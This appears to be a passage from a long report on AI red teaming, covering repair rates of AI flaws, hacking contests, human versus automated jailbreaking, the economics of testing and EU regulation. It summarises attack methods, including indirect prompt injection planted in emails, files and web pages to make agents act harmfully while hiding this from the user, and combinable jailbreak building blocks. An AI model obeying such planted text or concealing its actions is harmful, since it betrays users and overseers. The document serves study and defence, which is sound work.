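Companies fix flaws in AI systems much less often than flaws in other software. Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes this largely to flaws inside the models, which the companies using them often can't fix. Sinha and colleagues likewise describe AI flaws that nobody can patch. When Ma and colleagues gave AI repair programs the flaws they had collected, the programs on average repaired fewer of them than of conventional flaws. Most of the 20 combinations of program and model failed completely on at least one category.

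Some companies may also leave the flaws unfixed because they consider them harmless. The rise in the repair rate from 21% to 38% in a year suggests that many of the earlier flaws were repairable and companies hadn't made the effort. The median repair took 36 days in 2026, up from 19 days in 2025. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt thinks companies fixed only the easy flaws at first and have now begun on the harder ones. This is plausible, but the median would also rise if companies were working more slowly.

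The low repair rate is discouraging for a company deciding whether to start an AI red team. If the company can't or won't fix most of what testers find, more testing will mainly produce a longer list of unfixed flaws. But a company has to know about a flaw to limit the damage it could do. It can often do this without repairing the model, for example by removing an agent's access to customer records.

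### Attacks that leave no record

A penetration tester's finding shows that an attack is possible, but doesn't show whether a criminal has tried it. In Cobalt's survey of 450 security professionals, 19% said their organisation had had a security incident involving a language model in the past year, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Even if every yes or no answer was correct, the true share among these organisations could be anywhere from 19% to 56%.

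Many of these incidents weren't attacks, since employees' unapproved use of AI caused 44% of them. If each affected organisation had one incident, only about 11% of organisations had an incident of any other kind. Casey writes that 75% of CISOs report AI security incidents, close to Kroll's figure of 76%. The wide spread in these figures probably reflects differences in what people count as an incident, as in Grosse and colleagues' survey, more than differences in the number of attacks.

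Companies have little reason to tell the public about an attack. Asana warned its customers privately, and the warning reached a wider audience because someone shared it on social media. Binance had to explain where more than $6 billion had gone but didn't describe its AI tool. A company that loses a few thousand customer records through a chatbot may have to inform a regulator, but it doesn't have to publish the prompt that caused the leak.

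Incident databases have the same gaps because they depend largely on press reports. Journalists cover famous companies and strange stories, and a reporter who writes that somebody "tricked a chatbot" won't use the words that Apruzzese and colleagues searched for. The databases also include cases where nothing has gone wrong. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026), an AI-summarised entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the launch of a product that might cause financial harm in future. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how often attacks happen.

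A lack of recorded attacks doesn't prove that many happen in secret. How much it tells us depends on what the attackers want. If criminals were regularly fooling banks' fraud models, the banks would notice the missing money, even if they didn't know how the criminals took it. Someone who copies private records through a chatbot, or steals a model by sending it queries, takes nothing the owner will miss. Companies that don't monitor their models, like those whose staff Mink and colleagues interviewed, could lose data this way for years.

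## Experiments on who can attack a model: experts, amateurs and automated tools

The shortage of people who know both security and machine learning is a serious obstacle to AI red teaming if only they can attack a model, but it explains less of why few companies have a red team if a student or a program can do much of the work. Contests and experiments since 2023 help show who can attack a model, though nearly all of them involved language models.

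### Two contests at DEF CON

In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave. They held more than 17,000 conversations in two and a half days, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organisers' summary. A college student who had come for the contest told Michigan Public (2023) that anyone could take part because the attacks used words instead of code. The organisers found that the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary chatbot use.

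ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of the submissions claiming to show faulty maths. They also accepted more than half of those meant to make a chatbot reveal a hidden credit card number or let the contestant into an invented company's network. Only 20% of attempts to get a model to excuse human rights violations succeeded. One well-known trick failed in all 580 tries.

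These rates overstate how often the contestants succeeded, because they submitted only 2,702 attempts from more than 17,000 conversations, presumably the ones they thought had worked. A wrong sum also isn't a security flaw. But the credit card task is close to what a bank would fear from its own chatbot, and a crowd of hackers and members of the public completed it without any mathematics.

The 2024 contest was harder. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls it less flashy and more procedural, because contestants had to report flaws in a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the judges wanted evidence that the model systematically violated a claim in its documentation. The 495 participants filed 200 reports, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage of review, usually because a report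 gave one more example of a known kind of failure.

McGregor and colleagues describe two participants. One, a security engineer, began with single prompts that got past the model's filter and was frustrated when the judges wanted more. After several conversations with them, he learned to show that the filter failed systematically, and he earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid out. The other, a policy researcher who had tested neural networks before, looked for uses that the documentation had failed to rule out and showed that the model would give legal advice, some of it invented. The judges changed the documentation as a result.

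The policy researcher almost certainly wrote CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, whose author won the prize for best single submission with a report on legal advice. The winner had eight prompts that worked reliably, and the judges asked for 20. In explaining the win, the author mentions understanding what counts as a flaw, knowing roughly what language models can do, and having a sense of which failures would hurt people. None of this requires knowing how to train a model, although experience with neural networks may have helped.

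The security engineer's story is encouraging for companies that hope to retrain their penetration testers. He could already get past a filter but lacked the habit of collecting statistical evidence, which he picked up in two days with coaching. But he is only one person, and although the judges considered him representative of the people at the convention, he won a bonus for the best body of work, so most participants probably learned less.

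### Novices, experts and the best few

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a controlled study that compared novices with experts. Its 92 participants rated their own knowledge of the subject from one to ten, and the researchers called the lower half novices and the upper half experts. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, and half of each group could use ChatGPT as an assistant.

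Experts got more detailed stories than novices, and got them more often. Some novices failed completely, but many succeeded, with more varied approaches than the experts', possibly because they knew fewer published prompts to copy. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. An "expert" was anyone who rated themselves at least six out of ten, and few went as high as eight, so the study can't show what a professional would have achieved. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date.

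Ability varies widely among players in newer contests. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* describes a contest with more than 200 players, many of whom solved very little. About 98% of active players completed the introductory task, but only 34% completed the last.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that was closer to the danger companies face. The 464 participants planted text in emails, files and web pages that an AI agent would read. They usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. Of their 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) worked. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier contest, reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had almost 2,000 participants and a similar success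 rate, with over 62,000 successes in about 1.8 million attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately affected their results. The average therefore overstates what a typical amateur can do. Contestants also saw the agent's whole conversation before they attacked, which a criminal usually couldn't do.

How much skill a tester needs seems to depend on the model. If each attempt were independent and had the average chance of working, a tester making 100 attempts would almost certainly break into an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would have only a 39% chance with Claude Opus 4.5. An amateur who finds nothing in an afternoon may be testing a strong model or may lack skill.

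A company can also use skilled attackers without hiring them, by holding a contest. The prize fund was $40,000, about a fifth of the median salary that Orbyt lists for one AI red-teaming specialist, although the contest cost more to run than the prizes alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further rounds up to August 2026 and a larger public bounty since. But most of the contest's sponsors are AI developers and government institutes, and a regional bank would find it harder to attract hundreds of attackers.

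Sometimes the rare skill is knowing a language rather than technical ability. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an exercise in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. An excellent hacker who spoke only English would have missed much of what the testers were looking for.

### Automated and manual attempts

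*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) contains the most quoted comparison of people and programs. The researchers analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges at Crucible, a practice site run by their employer, the AI red-teaming company Dreadnode. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

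The paper's 5.2% figure for automation probably counts each user once for every challenge they tried, which gives about 6,630 cases, 347 of them involving automation. The paper describes the figure as a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another, and both descriptions are probably wrong.

The bigger problem is that users chose for themselves whether to automate. Someone who writes a program to attack a model is probably more skilled and more determined than someone who types a few prompts and leaves. Mulla and colleagues point out that the choice also depends on the challenge, since people rarely automate one they can solve by hand in five minutes. That helps to explain why the median manual solution took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one 11.6.

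The labels also depended on persistence. The researchers first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. A trained classifier and two language models then sorted the less obvious sessions, but the classifier relied most heavily on the number of requests. A person who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Only about 2% of single attempts succeeded. At that rate, the number of tries alone could produce a large gap between manual and automated success rates, because eight independent tries, the average for a manual session, would give a 15% chance of success, while 100 would give 87%.

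More than half of the 347 automated cases also included manual sessions, and the paper counts these as automated even if a manual session found the answer. So the study doesn't show that programs are better than people at devising attacks. It does suggest that programs make it easier to keep trying, and a penetration tester who can write a script already has the skill to benefit from that.

A fair comparison would also hold people and programs to the same standard. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) counted a person's attack as successful only if the agent also finished its user's task. It didn't apply that condition to automated attacks, so the human success rate would look too low beside the automated one.

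Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, come closer to isolating the value of expertise. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. They called a combination universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

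| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expert combinations were 12 times as likely to work as those from random search on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But random search still found the weak points cheaply, at about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Experts and random search did best in the same areas (a correlation of 0.93), so the experts mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

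Their advantage came from concentrating on a few building blocks that work. Someone could acquire this valuable knowledge by practising on chatbots, without learning how to build one. The two zeros don't show that the other models are safe. If the random combinations were independent, up to 0.3% of all such combinations could still succeed, and Timm and colleagues didn't test attacks that adapt to a model's replies.

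### AI agents that test AI systems

Language models can now plan and run such attacks themselves. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave models 70 Crucible challenges, with the same instructions that people receive. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43. Leading models succeeded in 49% of runs on prompt injection, but even the best stayed below 26% on model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's answers). Those models are now outdated, so their scores are a poor guide to what an agent could do today. The set also had only one challenge on poisoning and one on model theft.

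The fake news experiment included an early version of the same idea. One language model repeatedly rewrote 766 prompts that had failed for participants, while another scored the results. Within 100 rounds, 729 of the prompts worked.

By November 2026 the attacker could be a small model running on a single graphics card. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used one in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* to test whether red-teamers' instructions affect what they find. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words. They then had the model rewrite five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, which differed in the kind of harm to look for and how precisely they named it. The model wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five targets, including a copy of itself, for a total of 22,500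 attacks.

About 17% of the attacks worked, but the rate varied with the instructions:

- Instructions that included examples led to a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without.
- Definitions of harm went with a lower rate, 15.1% compared with 18.7%.
- Instructions that named the harm broadly did best (18.3%), those with a middling level of detail did worst (16.1%), and the most specific came in between (17.3%).

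Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds that an attack succeeded by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). A company could therefore get a reassuring result only because it tested for the wrong kind of harm.

The first two comparisons are weaker than the third, because the examples and definitions were part of the original five sets of instructions, and something else in those sets may have made the difference. The study also had no human participants, and people might respond to the instructions differently from an AI attacker.

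Feffer and colleagues conclude that automation still needs people, since somebody has to write the instructions. A bank that tells an agent to look for offensive replies will learn little about whether a stranger can steal customer records. Choosing the threat and using the tools well both require knowledge of the business. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that in ordinary hacking contests, poor prompts and gaps in people's knowledge of the field often limited what they achieved with AI.

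People also have to judge whether replies are harmful. Feffer and colleagues used one language model to score every reply. This was practical for more than 20,000 replies, but the results depend on how well that model scored them. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges found that whether a reply was harmful could depend on the law, the culture or the user's intent, and they consulted legal and other experts. The red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed distrusted the automated tools available to them for similar reasons.

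Getting a flaw fixed takes someone who understands the whole system. While reviewing reports, the DEF CON judges noticed that OLMo's filter was set more loosely than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it instructed the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer. An agent could have produced hundreds of successful attacks without anyone realising that they all had this cause.

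### Twelve professionals and fifteen students

If testers can learn most of the work, it matters who needs which training. Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university alumni network. They reported that concern about attacks was linked to a background in security but not to one in machine learning, which would suggest that machine learning engineers most need to hear about the danger.

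The paper's tables don't support the claim. The paper measured concern by how relevant people thought security was to machine learning. Only one of the seven people with an education in security called it extremely relevant, compared with three of the five without.

The calculation is wrong too. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability of a table at least as unusual as the observed one if there were no link. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a link. Kakkad and colleagues calculated only the probability of the exact table they observed, which is never larger than the p-value. The full test gives about 0.07 for security education, not the 0.035 they reported, and about 0.8 for security experience, not 0.017. Although the paper labels the table for machine learning education inconsistently, the p-value there also seems to be about 0.07, so the contrast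 between the security and machine learning backgrounds disappears.

The survey was too small to give a reliable estimate, even with correct arithmetic. Seven of the 12 respondents said they kept up with threats to machine learning. If the 12 had been a random sample of professionals, the true share could still be anywhere from 28% to 85%.

Kakkad and colleagues also gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University two 15-minute hacking exercises. Most of the students specialised in information security and only two in AI. In the first exercise, they typed sentences into a model that retrained itself after each one, until it could sort six test sentences with enough confidence. Twelve succeeded, but the task was to train a model rather than attack it. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would misclassify a cookie, and nobody succeeded.

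This fits the idea that security students can't poison a model without learning more about machine learning. But there was no group of machine learning students to compare them with, and 15 minutes is very short. Eight of the 15 said it was enough time, which suggests that some were stuck for ideas. None of the 15 succeeded, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

The students also had little chance to practise attacking models. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from hacking exercises, but only one had learned about attacks on models that way. Better exercises would be an easy improvement, regardless of the survey's results.

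### Tasks that still need machine learning knowledge

The experiments suggest that much of the testing of a chatbot or an agent doesn't require deep knowledge of machine learning. People without it can look for prompt injection, leaks of hidden information and harmful replies, and automated tools can make the thousands of attempts needed. A well-defended model requires a more experienced attacker, but the experience that matters seems to be in attacking models rather than in machine learning. Someone on the team still has to know enough statistics to tell a systematic flaw from a prompt that worked by chance.

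Testing for poisoning, model theft and extraction of training data takes machine learning skills. To test properly for poisoning, a tester has to predict how altered examples will change a model after training, and usually has to train copies to check. To test for model theft, the tester has to choose queries, train a substitute on the answers and measure how closely it matches the original. To test for extraction, the tester has to distinguish text the model memorised from text it made up, which is hard without access to the training data and an understanding of how models memorise.

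The contests hardly covered these three, so the case for treating them separately is based more on what the work involves than on experiments. Crude versions can be easy, as the data labellers who sabotaged their own work showed, and AI agents may soon do much of the rest if they don't already. Which companies need the expertise also depends on who trained the model. A shop that rents its chatbot can leave most of these tests to the supplier, but a bank that trains a fraud model on its customers' records has no supplier to do them.

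## The economics and the rules: when a company gains by paying for testing

A bank that trains its own fraud model may still decide that testing it costs more than it saves. Let *C* be the yearly cost of an AI red team and *p* the probability of a serious attack in a given year. The attack would cost the company *L* and other people *E*, for example if it exposed customers' records to thieves. Testing followed by repair removes a share *r* of the risk. The company saves money if *r* × *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, and society as a whole gains if *r* × *p* × (*L* + *E*) exceeds *C*.

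### An example with invented figures

Suppose a team costs $2 million a year, the chance of a serious attack is 10%, and an attack would cost the company $20 million and other people $60 million. Suppose also that testing and repair remove 40% of the risk. All figures in this example are invented unless a source is named.

The company expects to lose $2 million a year on average (10% of $20 million). The team would save it $0.8 million but costs $2 million, so the company declines to pay for it. The team would reduce everyone's losses, including the company's, by $3.2 million, so society would be $1.2 million better off. Even a perfect team wouldn't make the company a profit here, since removing all of the risk would save only the $2 million that the team costs.

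An outside test that costs $100,000 and removes 15% of the risk would save the company $0.3 million, so it is worth buying. It would also prevent $0.9 million of expected losses to other people. After the fee, society would be $1.1 million better off, almost as much as with the team. On these figures, the public has a strong interest in companies testing their AI, but little in whether the testers are employees.

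A company with three such systems would save $2.4 million if one team could cover them all. That would pay for the team, but three outside tests would leave the company with more money. The team becomes the better choice only when the company has a fourth system.

| Similar systems | Company's net gain from a team | Company's net gain from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1.2 million | $0.2 million |
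| 3 | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $0.8 million |

This assumes that the team tests the fourth system as thoroughly as the first, and that one outside test a year is enough. If a system changes every few months, the company may need several outside tests a year, which strengthens the case for the team.

A company could also hire a single specialist, which would be cheaper than a full team. Orbyt puts the median salary for an AI red-teaming specialist at $195,000, so one might cost $300,000 a year with benefits and tools. For a company with one system, hiring one would be a better buy than the outside test if the specialist removed more than 25% of the risk. One practitioner's estimate implies a cost of half a million dollars per expert, in which case the specialist would have to remove more than 35%.

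The assumption that a team removes 40% of the risk may be generous. Cobalt's clients fixed only 38% of the serious flaws its testers found in AI systems. If every flaw carried the same risk, a company with that repair rate would remove only 38% of the risk, even if its team found every flaw. It could remove more of the risk by fixing the most dangerous flaws first.

The probability of an attack is the hardest figure to estimate. In the example, a team for one system is worth its cost if the yearly probability is above 25%. An executive who thinks it is 10% and one who thinks it is 30% will reach opposite decisions, and the public record of attacks is too limited to show which estimate is right.

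### Which companies should have a team

This model includes all three explanations for the lack of AI red teams. A shortage of skilled people raises pay and therefore *C*. Weak incentives mean that much of the harm is in *E*, which the company doesn't pay. If the risk is small, *p* × *L* is small. A company may have no team because all three apply moderately, even if no single one would be enough to stop it.

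The economic model predicts AI red teams at companies that can spread the cost over many AI systems, or over many products built on one AI model. It also predicts them at companies that are famous targets or for which an attack would be very expensive. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fit this description, unlike a retailer with one chatbot. Large banks with dozens of AI models ought to be the next to form teams.

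The fit is only weak evidence for the model. The same companies can outbid others for skilled staff, so a skills-based explanation predicts much the same thing.

Small companies have another reason not to test. A start-up with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, however much damage it does, because it would go bankrupt first. The $100,000 outside test would then save it only $75,000. Some of the companies with the least financial reason to test may therefore be young ones that rushed to release an agent.

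### The Gordon–Loeb limit

Security economists have a well-known result on how much a company should spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *v* be the probability that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing more on security, and let *T* be the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful one would do. The expected loss is then *vT*. If the company spends an amount *z*, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the company's net benefit is:

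[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *T* − *z*

Each extra dollar does less good than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar of spending would prevent only one more dollar of expected loss. How soon that happens depends on the formula for *S*, and Gordon and Loeb examined two families of formulas:

- *v* / (α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is
- *v*^(α*z* + 1), where extremely vulnerable information is very expensive to protect

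With both formulas, the best amount to spend is at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss, and often much less. With the first formula and β = 1, the best share is (√*x* − 1)/*x*, where *x* is α*vT*, and this never exceeds 25%. If the expected loss is $200,000 and α is 0.00001, *x* is 2 and the company should spend about $41,000. That leaves 71% of the risk, because removing more would cost more than it saved.

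The company in the example has an expected loss of $2 million, so the limit would be about $0.74 million. The outside test costs much less than that, and the team costs far more. For society, the expected loss is $8 million and the limit is $2.9 million, which is enough to pay for the team. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that counting other people's losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of those losses.

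However, the limit applies only if the company cares solely about average results, so that it would pay nothing extra to avoid a gamble, and if the possible loss isn't catastrophic. The company must also be able to spend in small steps and already have security staff and basic protections, so that it faces no new fixed costs.

A first AI red team doesn't meet the last condition, since the company has to hire people and buy tools before it gets any results. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge in a footnote that a fixed cost can raise the best total spending above the limit, and that a large enough fixed cost makes it best to spend nothing. They also didn't model a single investment that protects several sets of information with related risks, which is when a team makes most sense. So a cost above 37% of the expected loss isn't enough reason on its own to reject an AI red team. Comparing *r* × *p*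 × *L* with *C* is cruder but accounts for the fixed cost.

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the limit to many more formulas, while Willemson and Hausken found cases in which it fails. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) treats the original model as the special case in which attackers don't respond to the defences. But a thief who can no longer fool a bank's chatbot may try the bank's staff instead, so the bank saves less than the model suggests.

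Gordon and Loeb's second formula also gives a result that seems relevant to prompt injection. With α at 0.00001 and *T* at $400,000, the company should spend nothing if *v* is below about 10% or above about 70%. Extremely vulnerable information costs too much to protect for the small improvement the spending brings. If an attacker who can reach a model will nearly always fool it eventually, a little more work on making the model resistant may be wasted, and the company would do better to remove the model's access to customer records.

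*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, λ is the size of the loss from a breach and θ is how capable the AI is. The first dollar of AI-specific defence prevents λθ dollars of expected loss. If λθ is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing. Above that, it should spend √(λθ) − 1 on defence for each unit of AI it uses, so at λθ = 4 it spends one unit per unit of AI. A company could therefore be right to spend nothing this year but need to start spending after it moves to a more capable model. Each company would have to estimate its own λθ from the same limited record of attacks.

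### Losses that fall on other people

In the example, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that incentives like these explain security failures at least as well as a lack of technical knowledge does. One of his examples is cash machine fraud. If a customer in the US disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

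This is useful evidence because the banks had similar machines and presumably similar access to engineers. The comparison covers only a few countries, which may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a company can have the necessary people and use them badly if someone else pays for its mistakes.

Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but wouldn't spend even $1 to stop criminals using their computers to attack Amazon. Similarly, a company with an AI agent has good reason to stop an attacker from using the agent to empty the company's bank account, but much less reason to stop one from using it to send fraudulent emails to strangers.

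The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the argument to AI developers. Many potential harms fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. If a chatbot leaks 100,000 customers' details and some of those customers are defrauded two years later, few will be able to show where the thief got the information.

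Anderson gives another reason to expect only modest savings from testing. He imagines a program with a million flaws, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, which gives only a 1% chance of finding the attacker's flaw. (Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, apparently an arithmetic error.) A repair that removes a whole class of flaws at once helps the defender far more. This is a good argument for having testers who can influence a system's design, which is easier for employees than for a firm that visits once a year.

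### Buyers who can't judge security

Companies would test more if customers paid extra for secure products, but customers usually can't tell which products are secure. Anderson explains this with George Akerlof's example of a used-car market, which has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will offer about $2,000, the average. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers realise this the price falls to $1,000.

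A firm that pays for thorough testing of its customer service chatbot, and charges more to cover it, may compete with a firm that does no testing but also describes its chatbot as secure. A buyer who can't tell the two chatbots apart will choose the cheaper one, so the careful firm either cuts its testing or loses the sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this argument about the developers of the most advanced models and proposes independent audits so that buyers can see the difference.

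Audits have to measure the right thing. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a simulated market in which people choose between good and bad AI systems. Some of the bad systems score well on outside tests, and their sellers have an incentive to advertise the scores. A badge can help if a low score reliably identifies a bad system, but buyers will still mistake some bad systems for good ones unless they also learn whether the systems score as well on other tasks. Security certificates could have the same weakness if they cover the wrong kind of attack.

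It also matters who pays the examiner. Under the old Orange Book scheme, the US government evaluated the products it would itself rely on. European governments introduced a scheme in which the seller paid a commercial laboratory, and the later Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Anderson writes that sellers then looked for the laboratory that would evaluate their products most leniently. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. Firms that sell AI tests are similarly tempted to please their clients, as two of the Chinese testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues found.

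### The reward for being first

Testing also takes time, and in some markets the first product to attract many users wins. Anderson gives three reasons: a product such as a word processor becomes more useful as more people use it, software is expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and customers find it costly to switch. He concludes that what he calls the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was perfectly rational.

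Anderson finished the paper shortly after 11 September 2001, and Bill Gates sent his memo on security the following January. Microsoft's shift is consistent with the paper's argument, because Windows had already won its market by then, so the company could stop work for a while and fix its software.

AI products have some of the same features. A company that has connected an agent to its email, documents and accounts won't want to repeat that work with a competitor's agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

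Even a short delay can change the result in the example. Suppose the product will earn $10 million a year in profit and the outside test delays it by a week. The delay costs about $190,000, which cancels nearly all of the $200,000 the company would have gained. With a two-week delay, the company would lose money on the test. Testing during development would avoid much of this cost.

### Reputation, liability and large customers

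The gap between the company's losses and everyone else's may be smaller than the example suggests. An attack that badly damages a company's reputation drives away customers, which increases *L*. In the example, the team pays for itself if an attack would cost the company $50 million, so an extra $30 million in lost business would be enough. This gives well-known companies a strong reason to test, but the reason is weaker for attacks that nobody hears about.

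Courts can also make a company pay for harm to others. If *s* is the share of *E* that the company has to pay, the team saves it money when *r* × *p* × (*L* + *sE*) is more than *C*. With the invented figures, this happens when the company is liable for more than half of other people's losses. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) used legal cases to estimate how much of this harm firms must legally pay for.

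*Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a ruling required Air Canada to honour a discount its chatbot had invented, and that the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking at least $110 million from Google over allegedly defamatory AI search summaries. Both of these recent cases concern an AI system's own mistakes and involve no attacker. They give companies a reason to test for false answers, but such testing need not include prompt injection.

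*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares liability, which applies after harm occurs, with regulation, which sets requirements beforehand. Liability lets the company choose the cheapest way to reduce the risk, which might be to give the agent fewer permissions. But liability works badly if victims can't trace the harm or the company can't afford to compensate them. Regulation avoids both problems, although it may lead companies to do whatever satisfies the regulator most cheaply.

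Large customers may have more influence than courts because they can refuse to buy. If a hospital group will sign a $3 million contract only with a supplier that has tested its AI, the test is worth buying even if the supplier thinks an attack is very unlikely. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists success in competitive procurement as one of the benefits of an audit for developers. But the customer will probably trust an independent report more than the supplier's own staff, so this pressure is more likely to lead suppliers to buy outside tests than to create AI red teams.

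### How penetration testing became routine

Ordinary penetration testing also faced uninformed buyers and impatient managers, and outside requirements helped overcome both obstacles. One of the most influential is PCI DSS, a security standard that the payment card networks introduced in 2004. Shops that accept cards must follow it under their contracts. It requires a penetration test of the systems that handle card data at least once a year and after any significant change.

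A retailer subject to this rule can justify a test without estimating the probability of an attack, because being able to take card payments is worth far more than the price of the test. Many small shops avoid the requirement by letting a payment company handle the card data, which may help to explain why only 13% of British businesses had a penetration test in a year.

Governments have also led companies to pay for testing, by requiring it of their suppliers. Companies that sell cloud services to US federal agencies usually need approval from a programme called FedRAMP, whose long-standing rules include a yearly penetration test by an accredited outside assessor. A supplier that wants this business has to pay for the test, and can then show the result to other customers.

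Financial regulators require testing directly. New York's regulator requires the firms it supervises, apart from many small ones, to have a qualified internal or external tester carry out a penetration test every year. The EU has a more demanding requirement for its most important financial firms, called threat-led penetration testing. A red team uses intelligence about real attackers to carry out a controlled attack on the firm's critical live systems (text reproduced by Springlex, 2025). Selected firms generally have to do this at least every three years.

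These rules seldom require a company to employ the testers. The definition of a red team in the EU rules for financial firms covers "internal or external" testers, according to Glama's copy. The largest banks must use external testers, and other firms that use their own staff must hire external testers for every third test. So penetration testing became routine largely as a service that companies buy, and rules on AI could easily lead companies to buy red teaming in the same way.

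A bank's threat-led test could include an AI agent if the agent is part of a critical live system. But the red team may reach the bank's data without interacting with the model, and the bank would then have met the testing requirement without learning whether someone could fool the agent.

### What the EU requires for AI

The clearest legal requirement for adversarial testing of AI, in the EU's AI Act, applies to very few companies. Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, says that developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm must evaluate them, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took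 more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold now under review.

The Act doesn't require these developers to have an AI red team. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage, allows "internal or independent external testing". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which is firmer than the Act about outside tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires them to have qualified outside evaluators assess a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they can't find anyone suitable after reasonable efforts.

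Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta hasn't, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and that some covered independent external evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients. A request isn't a finding that anyone has broken the law, but developers now have to assume that the Commission may check whether they comply.

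None of this applies to a retailer that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that its safety chapter concerns providers of the models, not providers of AI systems.

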